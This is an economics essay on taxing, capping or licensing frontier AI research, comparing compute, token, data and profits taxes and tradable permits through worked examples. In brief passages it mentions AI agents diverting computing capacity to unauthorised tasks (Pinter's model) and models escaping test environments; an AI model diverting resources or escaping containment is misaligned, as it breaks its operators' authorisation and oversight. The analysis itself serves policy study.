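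A tax on all compute also makes safety research more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing firms that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with performance compute raised to the power β. Safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, grows with safety compute raised to the power α, divided by performance raised to the power θ. When θ is high, more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

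Halving both uses of compute multiplies safety by 2^(θβ − α). With α and β both at 0.5, safety rises by 41 percent if θ is 2 and falls by 16 percent if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical firms, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so the sign of this effect is unknown.

A tax credit for safety research could offset the higher price. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel) proposes one, along with public spending on safety, financed by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. The aim is to make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". Leaving capability research profitable makes the credit easier to win support for in a country that fears losing a race to China, but it gives firms no reason to slow down.

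### Gradual and all-or-nothing responses

In the two-firm example, research falls smoothly as the tax rises because returns diminish. Each firm always has some unit of research that is barely worth doing, and a slightly higher tax leads the firm to drop it.

Now suppose each unit earns a firm 10, with no rise in cost as it adds units, up to a limit of 10 units set by its supply of chips. A tax of 9.9 removes no units, because each still earns a small profit, while a tax of 10.1 removes them all. The corrective tax of 7 would rightly change nothing, because the firm would still gain 3 more from each unit than everyone else loses. But if the harm were 7 instead of 3, the correct tax would be 11 and research should stop. A regulator who underestimated that harm by 2 would charge 9 and get no reduction.

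Guerreiro and colleagues find both all-or-nothing and gradual responses to a tax in one model. A developer can sell licences to an AI algorithm in two periods, and every licence in a period brings the same net gain. In the second period, a tax per licence therefore leads to either full release or withdrawal. The best tax is zero if the algorithm is worth releasing and the full licence price if it is not. In the first period, the developer may run a limited test to learn about the risks. Each extra tester adds less information than the last, so a higher tax shrinks the test gradually.

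When firms have limited compute, a low tax may not slow research, even if returns diminish. If each firm in the two-firm example had only 6 units of compute, it would use all 6 if untaxed, and a tax of up to 4 per unit would raise money without slowing research. Firms in Gan's model reach such a limit when the contest is twice as decisive as in the main example. They put 95 percent of their compute into research, which is all the model leaves after safety work.

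When the winner takes the whole prize, a rising tax can reduce research in steps. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each must either commit 10 units of research, at a pre-tax cost of 1 per unit, or stay out. If both compete, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50, so both stay in as long as the tax is below 4 per unit. Between 4 and 9, only one firm can compete profitably, and above 9 neither can. The drop from two firms to one may do society little harm, since the remaining firm still makes the discovery.

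If the firms could choose any amount of research up to 10 units, and the firm that did more always won, a tax below 4 would again have no effect, because a firm that cut its research even slightly would be certain to lose the prize. Above 4, no fixed pair of choices is stable, so each firm has to choose its amount unpredictably. Average research then falls gradually as the tax rises, reaching 5 units per firm at a tax of 9.

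Research responds more smoothly to a tax when chance helps decide who wins, because a firm that does slightly less research gives up only a little of its chance of winning. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses contests in which chance affects the result and each unit of effort costs more than the last. In these contests, effort rises steadily with the value of the prize. The response can still be steep. Gan finds that making the contest half as decisive cuts the research share from 50 to 8 percent.

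### When the same tax allows two outcomes

Research can also jump because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose racing is worth 2 more to a firm than going slowly if its rival goes slowly, and 6 more if its rival races, because a firm left behind would lose most of its customers. Both firms race if the tax on racing is below 2, and both go slowly if it is above 6. Between 2 and 6 there are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both go slowly.

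A government that raised this tax in small steps might see no effect until the rate reached 6, when both firms would stop racing. It could then lower the tax to 3 without restarting the race, provided each firm still expected the other to go slowly. In such a case, an announcement that changed expectations might slow the firms as much as a higher rate would.

Fudenberg and Koh model firms racing ahead of a safety threshold that advances at speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, permanent restraint is impossible when that hazard is less than (1 − g)(α − β), and constant racing is not an equilibrium when it exceeds (1 − g)α. Between those values, either outcome is possible.

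Fudenberg and Koh's model has no tax, but a profits tax whose rate rose with capability could reduce α by some amount s. With invented values of α = 2, β = 0.5, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, the firms would race if s were below 0.3, might race or hold back if it were between 0.3 and 0.8, and would have no racing equilibrium if it were above 0.8. The gain from racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gains only 1.5 percent by racing at once instead of waiting for the rival to catch up.

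In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss for the whole economy. The prospect of that loss makes useful work less rewarding to the agents, so they divert more. An economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion, even without a race.

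Pinter also shows that a charge on AI capacity can reduce welfare when there are two industries. In an example with software and consumer devices, more AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The higher price draws the software firms' agents back to useful work, and total diversion falls. A small charge on AI capacity in the device industry would reverse these effects and reduce welfare. The model concerns AI in ordinary production, so it applies more to a broad compute tax than to a tax limited to frontier research.

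The tax schedule can itself create a bad equilibrium. A regulator following Pigou might set the tax equal to the marginal harm at the observed level of activity. If harm levels off when activity is heavy, the marginal harm is low there, so the tax is also low and the heavy activity continues. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) proves that the cost of such an outcome can exceed the lowest achievable cost by any factor. The problem disappears if each unit does more harm than the one before.

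Babaioff and colleagues show that a flat tax limits the damage when the regulator knows the range of possible marginal harms. If the marginal harm always lies between 1 and 100, a flat tax of 10 keeps the total cost within 10 times the best possible. Their model describes a large population using a shared resource such as a public road, so the exact figures do not apply to a handful of AI firms.

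*Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a technology that creates a lasting hazard once it passes a threshold, even if every firm then stops. Firms hold back only if going further would raise the hazard, so a severe hazard that stays flat past the threshold does not restrain them. The danger from AI could well level off in this way. A tax equal to the marginal harm would not restrain firms either, because further research would add no danger and the tax would be zero. To prevent the hazard, a regulator would have to set a charge for crossing the threshold before any firm crossed it.

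### Arriving later or stopping lower

The two-firm example treats research that a firm doesn't do this year as research it never does, but a tax may only postpone it. Suppose a firm needs 30 units of research to reach some technology level. It gets there in three years at 10 units a year, or in ten years at 3 units a year. If each unit causes harm of 3 whenever it is done, total harm is 90 either way.

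Delay reduces total harm if safety improves in the meantime. If the harm per unit falls by 10 percent a year, the total is about 81 for the fast firm and 59 for the slow one. But doing a unit this year instead of next year adds only 0.3 of harm, because the unit would still cause 2.7 if done later. A regulator who expects the firm to reach the same level eventually should therefore base the part of the tax that covers harm to outsiders on 0.3 rather than 3.

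The delay is also shorter than the cut in research suggests if compute keeps growing, as it does in Gan's main example. The arrival date there, in months for a research share of x percent, is

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

A 70 percent cut, as in the two-firm example, would reduce the research share from 50 to 15 percent and move arrival from month 18 to about month 25. If progress were proportional to the research share, arrival would move to month 60. The difference is partly due to growth in compute and partly because, at any given level of capability, progress rises only with the square root of research compute. The firms end at the same technology level in every case.

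A tax lowers the final level of a technology only if it makes the next advance permanently unprofitable. With constant returns, a flat rate cannot make a developer stop partway. Koh and Sanguanmoo give an example in which a developer gains or loses a fixed amount for each level of a technology, depending on whether the technology turns out to be beneficial or harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer gains 10 per level if the technology is beneficial, which has a 90 percent chance, and loses 20 if it is harmful. It expects to gain 7 per level, so it advances as far as possible under any flat tax below 7 per level and does not advance at all under a higher one.

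Suppose the regulator shares those gains and losses but also suffers an extra loss equal to the square of the level if the technology is harmful. The expected extra loss from one more level is then 0.2 times the level already reached, which equals 7 at level 35. The regulator would want research to stop there. A tax that started at zero and rose by 0.2 with each level would make the developer stop at the same level, because another level would no longer be profitable.

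A flat tax works better on a developer that dislikes risk. Even without a tax, such a developer limits how far it takes a technology, because the further it goes, the more it would lose if the technology proved harmful. A flat tax lowers that limit, whatever the developer believes about the odds of harm.

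## When a tax does better than a cap

A regulator who knew every number in the two-firm example could get the same result with a tax of 7 per unit or a cap of 3 units per firm. The choice matters when the regulator has to guess what research is worth to the firms. A tax sets the price of research but lets the firms choose the amount, so a wrong guess leads to too much or too little research. If the regulator fixes the amount with a cap, a wrong guess means the firms give up more or less profit than expected.

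Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out whether setting the wrong price or the wrong quantity does more harm. He thought that most economists vaguely preferred prices and most other people preferred direct limits, and that neither group had a general argument. Finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantity. One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply planes would be inefficient, because some airlines could do it more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would avoid this, but nobody would know how many planes would turn up, and too few would be disastrous.

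### The two-firm example with an unknown

Suppose a, the value of a firm's first unit of research, is either 9 or 11 with equal probability. The firms know a, but the regulator must choose a rule without knowing it, and that rule will stay in place for some time. Each unit of research still causes harm of 7, with 4 falling on the rival and 3 on outsiders.

A tax of 7 leads each firm to do 2 units of research when a is 9 and 4 units when a is 11. Both amounts are ideal, because the tax makes the firm pay for exactly the harm it does. A cap of 3 allows one unit too many when a is 9 and one too few when a is 11.

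Now suppose each firm that does x units of research causes extra harm of x², so marginal harm is 7 + 2x and rises steeply. The best cap is 1 unit per firm. Under a tax of 9, which is the marginal harm at 1 unit, the firms do no research when a is 9 and 2 units when a is 11.

| Marginal harm | Rule | Welfare if a = 9 | Welfare if a = 11 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Tax of 7 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
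| Flat | Cap of 3 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Steep | Tax of 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Steep | Cap of 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Weitzman's formula gives the size of these differences. It concerns a desirable good, such as clean air, that costs something to produce. Here the good is research that a firm gives up. Its cost is the profit the firm forgoes, and its benefit is the harm that other people avoid. The advantage of a tax over a cap is

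Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Δ is expected welfare under the best tax minus expected welfare under the best cap. The variance σ² measures how far the regulator's estimate of marginal cost is likely to be from the truth. It is 1 in the example, because a is always 1 away from its average. C″ is how quickly the cost of giving up another unit rises as the firm gives up more, and it is also 1. B″ is how quickly the benefit of giving up another unit changes. It is 0 when marginal harm is flat and −2 when it is steep, because with steep harm the first units a firm gives up are the most harmful. Δ is ½ per firm with flat harm and −½ with steep harm, or 1 and −1 for the two firms together, as in the table.

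A tax does better than a cap when the firms' marginal cost of restraint changes faster than marginal harm does. Under a tax, firms gain by adjusting their research to what they know. But letting research swing up and down also adds harm, because an upward swing does more damage than an equal downward swing prevents.

The formula is an approximation for modest errors, and it assumes that no firm stops research altogether. In the steep case, a tax of about 9.7 would stop research when a is 9 and raise expected welfare to 2.7, still less than under the cap.

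C″ also determines how badly a tax can go wrong. If returns to research are nearly constant, C″ is close to zero, and a small mistake in the tax produces far too much research or almost none. A cap is then much safer if marginal harm rises at all. If firms have a fixed amount of compute, C″ is very large and the choice between a tax and a cap hardly matters. Weitzman adds that uncertainty about how strongly firms respond to a price favours a cap when marginal harm is rising, because it makes the amount of research under a tax vary more.

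### When only the harm is uncertain

Now let a be 10 for certain, and let the harm to outsiders be either 1 or 5 per unit instead of 3. The firms ignore that harm, so they do 3 units each under a tax of 7 or a cap of 3. Under either rule, welfare is 21 if the harm is low and −3 if it is high, for an average of 9. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, reached the same result for pollution taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights. Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, however great, therefore gives no reason to prefer a tax to a cap or a cap to a tax.

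This changes if danger and profit rise together. Suppose outsiders lose 2 per unit when a is 9 and 4 per unit when a is 11. The ideal amount of research is now 3 in both cases. A cap of 3 gives expected welfare of 9, while a tax of 7 gives only 8 because it lets firms expand when research is most harmful. The cap does better here even though each extra unit does as much harm as the last. Under that condition, it does better whenever an extra dollar of private value brings more than 50 cents of extra harm.

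Some AI research probably fits this pattern. A discovery that let AI systems automate more of AI research would be very valuable to its owner and would also increase the danger. But a method that made AI systems more reliable could raise profits and reduce harm, which would strengthen the case for a tax.

### Is the harm from AI research steep or flat?

The simplest argument for steep harm is that AI might become catastrophic once it passes some capability threshold. Suppose that, in the earlier example with flat harm of 7 per unit, a catastrophe follows if either firm does more than 2 units. A cap of 2 gives expected welfare of 8. A tax has to be at least 9 to hold the firms to 2 units when a is 11. At that rate they do nothing when a is 9, and expected welfare is 6. The regulator has to set the tax for the most eager firm it might face, so the tax holds back less eager firms more than necessary.

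That argument requires some idea of where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between technology levels 0 and 100, each level adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, so expected marginal harm is flat. If experts can narrow it down to between 40 and 45, each level in that range adds 20 points and the levels below 40 add nothing. Not knowing where the threshold is therefore favors a tax, while knowing roughly where it is favors a cap just below it. Expected marginal harm also rises as firms advance without disaster. If they reach level 60 safely, the threshold must lie in the remaining 40 levels, and the next level carries a 2.5 percent risk.

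Marginal harm might also be flat because there is no threshold and every advance carries some risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates step hazard from state hazard. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability the firm gains, regardless of speed. If every gain is about equally risky, marginal harm is flat. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use, and it builds up month by month even if capability stands still. Marginal harm could be steep if state hazard rises quickly with capability.

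Economists often argue for a carbon tax on the grounds that marginal harm is nearly constant in the short run. One year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so marginal harm barely changes during the year, even if it changes a great deal over a century. AI may develop too fast for this argument to apply. Gan's takeoff period lasts only 18 months at full speed, so marginal harm could change a lot before a legislature revised the tax.

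Capability has grown fairly smoothly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's total research compute with its models' time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Both have followed smooth exponential trends. But smooth growth in capability can produce a sudden increase in danger. For example, a cyberattack might have 20 steps and fail if any step fails. If an AI system's success rate on each step rose from 80 to 99 percent, its chance of completing the attack would rise from about 1 percent to 82 percent.

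Running the same tests of dangerous behaviour on each new model would give better evidence. If successful attacks or escapes from test environments increased in proportion to capability, marginal harm would look flat. If they stayed near zero for several models and then jumped, it would look steep. The severity of real incidents matters too. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so marginal harm would look very steep if a similar swarm soon did as much damage as Amodei fears.

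A regulator could also look for a threshold in the research process. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research without more compute. Sceptics argue that progress would slow if compute stayed constant, because new ideas get harder to find and require more experiments. If progress at constant compute instead sped up as AI took over more of the work, a little extra research near the point where the speed-up began could bring a large jump in capability.

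The case for a cap is strongest when experts can name a dangerous capability and estimate when it will arrive, as they might for fully automated AI research. A tax makes more sense when the goal is to slow research generally rather than to avoid a particular danger point, provided the most profitable research is not also the most dangerous.

### Combining a price with a limit

Under tradable permits, the regulator fixes the total amount of research and firms buy and sell the right to do it. Trade helps only if firms differ. Suppose each firm's a is 9 or 11, independently of the other's, and the extra harm is X²/2, where X is the firms' total research. This equals the earlier x² per firm when both do the same amount. Fixed caps of 1 unit each give expected welfare of 3. With trade, a firm whose a is 11 buys the permit of a rival whose a is 9, and expected welfare rises to 3.5, compared with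 3.2 under the best tax.

If the extra harm depends on each firm's own scale, one firm doing 2 units does more damage than two firms doing 1 unit each, and the same trade lowers expected welfare from 3 to 2.5. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that tradable permits are never the best choice when the benefits of limiting each activity are independent of one another. Frontier AI may be such a case. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, the danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone, not on the industry's total.

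A regulator can also sell extra permits at a fixed price, which puts a ceiling on the cost of complying. In the steep example where both firms have the same a, the regulator could issue permits for two thirds of a unit per firm and sell more at 9.67 per unit. When a is 9, extra permits are not worth the price, so each firm does two thirds of a unit. When a is 11, the firms buy enough to do one and a third units each. Both amounts are ideal, and expected welfare is 3.33, compared with 3 under the best cap. To set a price floor, the government buys back permits when their price falls too low, so firms do less research than the cap allows. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed combining pollution licences with a charge for exceeding them and a subsidy for leaving them unused.

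A price ceiling is risky if there is a threshold, because any firm willing to pay could cross it. A price floor avoids this risk because it can only reduce the amount of research.

A tax whose rate rises with a firm's scale can achieve the same result without permits. Weitzman (1978), in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, found that the best rule generally combines a price with a penalty that grows with the square of the firm's distance from a target. When the uncertainties are unrelated, the weight on the penalty should equal the steepness of marginal harm. In the steep example, each firm would pay 7x + x², so the rate starts at 7 and rises to 9 at one unit and 11 at two. The firms again choose the ideal amounts, and the regulator does not need to know which values of a are possible, because each firm's bill equals the harm it does.

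This is harder to arrange when harm depends on total research, because the right tax bill for OpenAI would depend on how much research Google did. Weitzman assumes that a regulator cannot charge a firm for its rivals' decisions, so the schedule can only approximate the harm. It should be steeper if firms tend to expand at the same time, as AI firms probably would after a breakthrough or a new generation of chips. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, also find that the price should rise more steeply when the regulator is less sure of industry-wide costs. They note that regulators rarely use economists' more elaborate schemes. A firm could also lower its bill under a rising rate by splitting its research among subsidiaries, so the tax office would have to add up their research.

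### Permits for compute

The most ambitious permit proposal is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Governments limit the production of compute and robots to fourfold growth a year and auction tradable permits to build them. By 2032, the US cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

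*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes this scheme as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. That is fair as a description of who pays and who receives the money, but Weitzman's distinction between prices and quantities still applies, because governments would know the quantity in advance and have to guess the price. The scenario puts the price of a robot permit at about $200,000 in 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan, predicts a higher price under the same assumptions.

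The compute cap might not slow frontier research. It allows fourfold annual growth, the rate Gan assumes without any cap, so it would bind only if AI-run factories could build chips even faster. Companies could also devote a larger share of their permitted compute to research. People might also train AI on chips the scheme doesn't cover. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, the plan might require permits for consumer chips too, or a redesign to stop people using them to train AI.

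Governments would also have to divide the caps among themselves. According to the review of *AI 2040*, there is no natural way to split the robot cap between China and the United States. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a scheme to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. It would require permits only for inference (running finished models for customers). They fear that limiting all AI computation would be "detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A regulator who wanted to slow that research would need a different scheme. Theirs might even speed it up, since a firm that served fewer customers could move the spare chips to research.

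Their permits are free, and a firm's allocation is its current amount of computation multiplied by a benchmark for power use and an adjustment factor. A firm that computes more receives more permits, so this is closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap on computation. They prove that permits reduce computation in a model where a firm chooses

x = (k/(c + p))^(1/(k+1))

Here c is the cost of a unit of computation, p is the price of a permit for it, and k measures how quickly extra computation improves performance. The permit price has the same effect as a tax. If k is 1 and permits double the cost of computation, the firm does 29 percent less computation. But the proof takes p as given. If the government issued more permits than firms wanted, the price would fall to zero and the permits would not reduce computation.

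Treating the price as given makes sense in a market with hundreds of traders, but Bornstein and Bedi themselves describe frontier AI as an oligopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Companies would seldom trade permits for those runs, and would negotiate the price privately when they did. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds few precedents for tradable permits outside environmental and natural-resource law, apart from isolated cases such as taxi licences and airport landing slots.

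With so few firms, a firm can also buy permits to keep a rival out. Suppose two firms hold one permit each and earn 10 apiece, while a firm with both permits would earn 30 with no competitor. Either firm could pay the other between 10 and 20 for its permit, and both would gain. Total research compute would stay the same, but the leader would have twice as much as before. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan's scenario assumes, the frontier would advance about 41 percent faster under the same cap.

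Letting firms save permits for later, as Bornstein and Bedi would, creates a similar problem. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* recommends saving for pollutants that accumulate, because the damage depends more on the total than on the timing. But if the danger from AI depends on how quickly capability rises, a firm could defeat the purpose of the cap by saving several years' permits for one enormous training run. The regulator could limit how many permits a firm may hold or save, but with three or four firms that would leave little to trade, and the scheme would amount to an ordinary cap on each firm.

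## What exactly is taxed

Taxes that raise the same amount of money from an AI firm could affect its research differently. A charge on each advance might make the firm stop sooner, a flat tax on profits might change nothing, and a fixed annual fee might make it go further. The effects differ because a firm deciding whether to advance weighs what it would gain against what it might lose, and these taxes reduce that gain and loss by different amounts.

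### When a racing firm stops

*Racing to Ruin* sets out the comparison in a model where a firm advances by one unit of technology a year until it stops for good. The firm's technology level is t, and its yearly profit at that level is π(t). While the leading firm advances, it creates a hazard λ of a disaster that would end all profits permanently. After it stops, the hazard disappears and the firm keeps earning from what it has built. For simplicity, suppose its rival has already stopped, so the rival's technology level stays fixed.

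A business that earns π a year for ever is worth π/r, where r is the discount rate. Another unit of technology would raise yearly profit by π′, and that increase is worth π′/r. But developing the unit brings a chance λ of losing the whole business, at an expected cost of λπ/r. The firm stops when the two amounts are equal, which happens when

π′(t)/π(t) = λ

With a hazard of 5 percent, for example, the firm stops once another unit would raise its profit by only 5 percent.

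Suppose a firm's annual profit at technology level t is √t, and the hazard and the discount rate are both 0.05. At level 10, the firm earns 3.16 a year, so the business is worth 63.2. Another unit would add 0.158 a year, worth 3.16 in total, but it would also bring a 5 percent chance of losing the 63.2, an expected loss of 3.16. The firm therefore stops at level 10.

The paper has no taxes. The results below extend its stopping condition to four of them, using invented rates.

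| Tax | The firm stops when | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | π′/r = λπ/r | 10 |
| One-off charge of 3 per unit of advance | π′/r − 3 = λπ/r | 4 |
| Flat profits tax at rate τ | (1 − τ)π′/r = λ(1 − τ)π/r | 10 |
| Fixed fee of 1 a year | π′/r = λ(π − 1)/r | 13.7 |
| Yearly charge of 0.1875 per unit of technology level | (π′ − 0.1875)/r = λ(π − 0.1875t)/r | 4 |

The one-off charge reduces the gain from advancing without affecting the existing business. At level 4, the next unit is worth 5 and the expected loss is 2, so a charge of 3 is just enough to stop the firm from advancing.

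A flat profits tax reduces the gain and the possible loss by the same percentage, so the firm would still stop at level 10 even if the tax were 90 percent.

The fixed fee makes the firm go further because the firm owes it whether or not it advances, and so has less to lose. At level 10, the fee reduces the value of the business from 63.2 to 43.2, so the expected loss from advancing another unit is 2.16, while that unit is still worth 3.16. If the firm owed the fee only in years when it advanced, the fee would work like a one-off charge of 1 per unit, and the firm would stop at level 7.3.

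The yearly charge on the technology level reduces both the gain from further research and the value of the existing business. Each extra unit costs the firm 0.1875 a year for ever, or 3.75 in total, compared with 3 under the one-off charge that stops it at the same level. The yearly charge has to be larger because it also makes the existing business less valuable. If profit rose in proportion to technology, the charge would take the same share of profit at every level and would not slow the firm at all. If profit rose faster, the charge would make the firm go further. With a profit of t², a yearly charge of 10 per unit moves the stopping point from 40 to about 45.6. A regulator who taxed an AI firm each year on its models' capability score would need to know how profit changes with that score, and that relationship could differ from one score to another.

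### Profits taxes that do slow research

A profits tax can slow a firm if it takes a larger share of additional profit than of existing profit. In the same example, a 75 percent tax on yearly profit above 1 would make the firm stop sooner, at level 4. There, it takes 75 percent of the gain from another unit but only 37.5 percent of existing profit. Faivre and Cen suggest excess-profit taxes of this kind for the risks of very large models, although they say such taxes do not put a price on each additional bit of harm.

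Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who study how governments could raise revenue as AI replaces labour, are more doubtful that such a tax changes behaviour. They argue that governments could tax rents at close to 100 percent without discouraging the activity that produces them, because a rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to go ahead. The extra profit in the example is different, since the firm takes the risk in order to earn it. A regulator would have to decide whether an AI firm's unusually high profits are rents or the reward that led it to take the risk.

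The effect of a profits tax also depends on whether the firm can deduct its research costs. Suppose each unit of advance costs the firm 1.5, so that it stops at level 6.25 if untaxed. With a 50 percent profits tax, the firm still stops at 6.25 if it can deduct research costs immediately, but stops at level 4 if it cannot deduct them at all. For equipment, US tax law is closer to immediate deduction because of bonus depreciation. Korinek and Lockwood add that when a firm can deduct both accelerated depreciation and interest, the tax on a debt-financed investment can become a subsidy.

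All these calculations assume that the rival has stopped. For two active firms that can see each other's decisions immediately, *Racing to Ruin* proves a lower and an upper limit on how far the leader goes. A flat profits tax does not change either limit, because it multiplies every payoff by the same number. The proofs require that profit is always positive, that the percentage gain from advancing falls relative to the hazard as a firm advances, and that this gain does not shrink when the rival is further ahead. Other taxes, such as a fixed fee or a charge on the technology level, could break one of these conditions, and the limits might no longer hold.

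### Tokens sold

The best-developed proposals for an AI-specific tax would tax what firms sell. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on a percentage tax on the tokens that AI companies sell to final customers. They want to protect public finances and living standards if AI displaces workers, and they would exempt sales to other businesses to avoid discouraging AI development. Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing AI services at the point of final consumption, and would exempt AI development from any tax on compute. A regulator who wanted to slow frontier research would tax development instead of final consumption.

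A token tax could even make firms go further. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, two firms sell the same product, and better technology reduces the cost of supplying it. Suppose the keenest customer would pay 8 for a unit that initially costs 1 to supply, and the hazard is 0.5. By the paper's formulas, the leading firm stops after cutting its costs by between 10 and 11 percent. With a 10 percent tax on sales, it stops after cutting them by between 18 and 20 percent. The tax reduces the firms' revenue, so they have less to lose, but they still keep the whole saving from cutting costs. In the formulas, this tax has the same effect as lowering the most the keenest customer would pay from 8 to 7.2, so the paper's limits still apply.

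The result depends on technology making the product cheaper to supply. If supplying customers cost nothing and technology only made the product more valuable, a percentage tax on sales would be a flat tax on profits and would not change when the firms stop.

Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers count the tokens and report them to the government. Counting is difficult because only the AI company can see how its model turned text into tokens, and many models produce reasoning tokens that customers never see. If an outside count failed, the cloud provider would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and if that failed too, auditors would inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues say only the inspection would work today, because the methods for the other two steps do not yet exist.

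A tax on tokens sold would miss most frontier research, even if every token were counted correctly, because a firm sells nothing when it trains a model or uses its own model to design the next one. The tax would miss most of a firm's safety research for the same reason, though outside researchers who pay to test the firm's models would owe it unless they were exempt.

### Training compute and research compute

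Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Irwin and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and a US executive order issued under President Biden, since revoked, both used it as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk. Cloud providers already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. A firm with its own data centres would have to report its use, and the government would need a way to check those reports. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but they present both as subjects for further study.

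A tax on training compute would miss research done by running finished models. An AI agent that writes code for an experiment or analyses the results is doing inference. As such agents take over more of the work, a firm could do more research without a matching increase in its tax bill.

Taxing all research compute would close that gap, but a tax office would have to know the purpose of each computation. A firm might use the same model on the same chips to fix both a customer's software and its own training software, and the records of the two jobs could look almost identical.

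The government could avoid the question by taxing all compute, including what firms use to serve customers. But that would make their existing business less profitable, so they would have less to lose. In the √t example, suppose a compute tax costs a firm 3 per unit of advance plus 1 a year for serving customers. The firm would stop at level 5.4, compared with 4 under a tax on research alone.

Better algorithms weaken any tax on compute. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a company that halves the number of calculations it needs to write the code for a website. Its FLOP tax also halves, although the code is worth as much as before. They see this as a weakness in a tax meant to raise revenue, but it applies equally to one meant to slow progress. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, then after three years a constant tax per FLOP would add only an eighth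 as much to the cost of reaching it. The tax would also make such savings more valuable, so firms might put more effort into finding them.

A size threshold would exempt small projects, but Faivre and Cen warn that such thresholds are brittle and encourage firms to reorganise around them. A firm might, for instance, divide one large training run into several smaller ones. A tax on every training run would also affect companies that build products on someone else's model. Most of them train the model further to suit their purpose, and the tax might lead them to use it unadapted.

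Faivre and Cen also consider a sales tax on compute that firms buy from data centres. Large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres. A tax on each hour of computing would prevent this if it covered internal use, but a percentage tax would not work for internal use, which has no sale price.

### Training data

A data tax would apply to the material firms feed into their models. Sammet and Wale proposed one at a hackathon on ways to slow progress towards AGI. A simple fee per byte would hit medical imaging and genomics, which use huge datasets but pose no AGI risk. Sammet and Wale would therefore tax the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters, the internal values a model adjusts as it learns. The rate would also depend on the type of data.

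In the proposal's example, the tax rate is chosen so that a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of its training run. At that rate, a model with one million parameters trained on 10 gigabytes of text would owe about $1.27.

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training data, so this tax would resemble one on training compute. Both would miss research that runs finished models. This tax could also miss training in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, which may require little outside data, unless it counted those attempts as data.

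Sammet and Wale propose measuring data from the logs that most operators of AI chips already keep. Firms would have to store these logs for at least a year, and deleting them would count as serious tax evasion. To stop a firm from training a model in small steps, each model would come with a record of the data used to train it. A firm could not change a few parameters and call the result a new model, because a new model's parameters would have to start from constant or random values.

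They prefer a tax that rises in proportion to a model's size over one that is negligible for small models and suddenly prohibitive for large ones. If the tax on a model big enough to be AGI is $1 trillion, and someone finds a way to build AGI with half as many parameters, the proportional tax falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. A very steep tax might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million. A steep schedule worked well in the earlier comparison of taxes and caps when marginal harm rose steeply and the regulator knew where, but better algorithms can move that point while the law stays the same.

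Firms would pay no tax on large models they had already trained, so the tax would favour the current leaders. It would also cover training that makes a model safer, although Sammet and Wale suggest spending some of the revenue on safety research.

### Research spending

A tax on research spending would cover the salaries of people looking for better algorithms, which a compute tax misses. Firms would measure the spending themselves and tax officials would audit it. Firms that claim research tax credits already report this spending, but a tax would reverse their incentive to describe work as research. Faivre and Cen expect firms to relabel AI work as ordinary business wherever the tax depends on the difference.

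They suggest instead that the government could tax all the data-centre activity of any company that markets itself to customers as an AI company. This would be easier to administer, but it would again tax the existing business along with the research.

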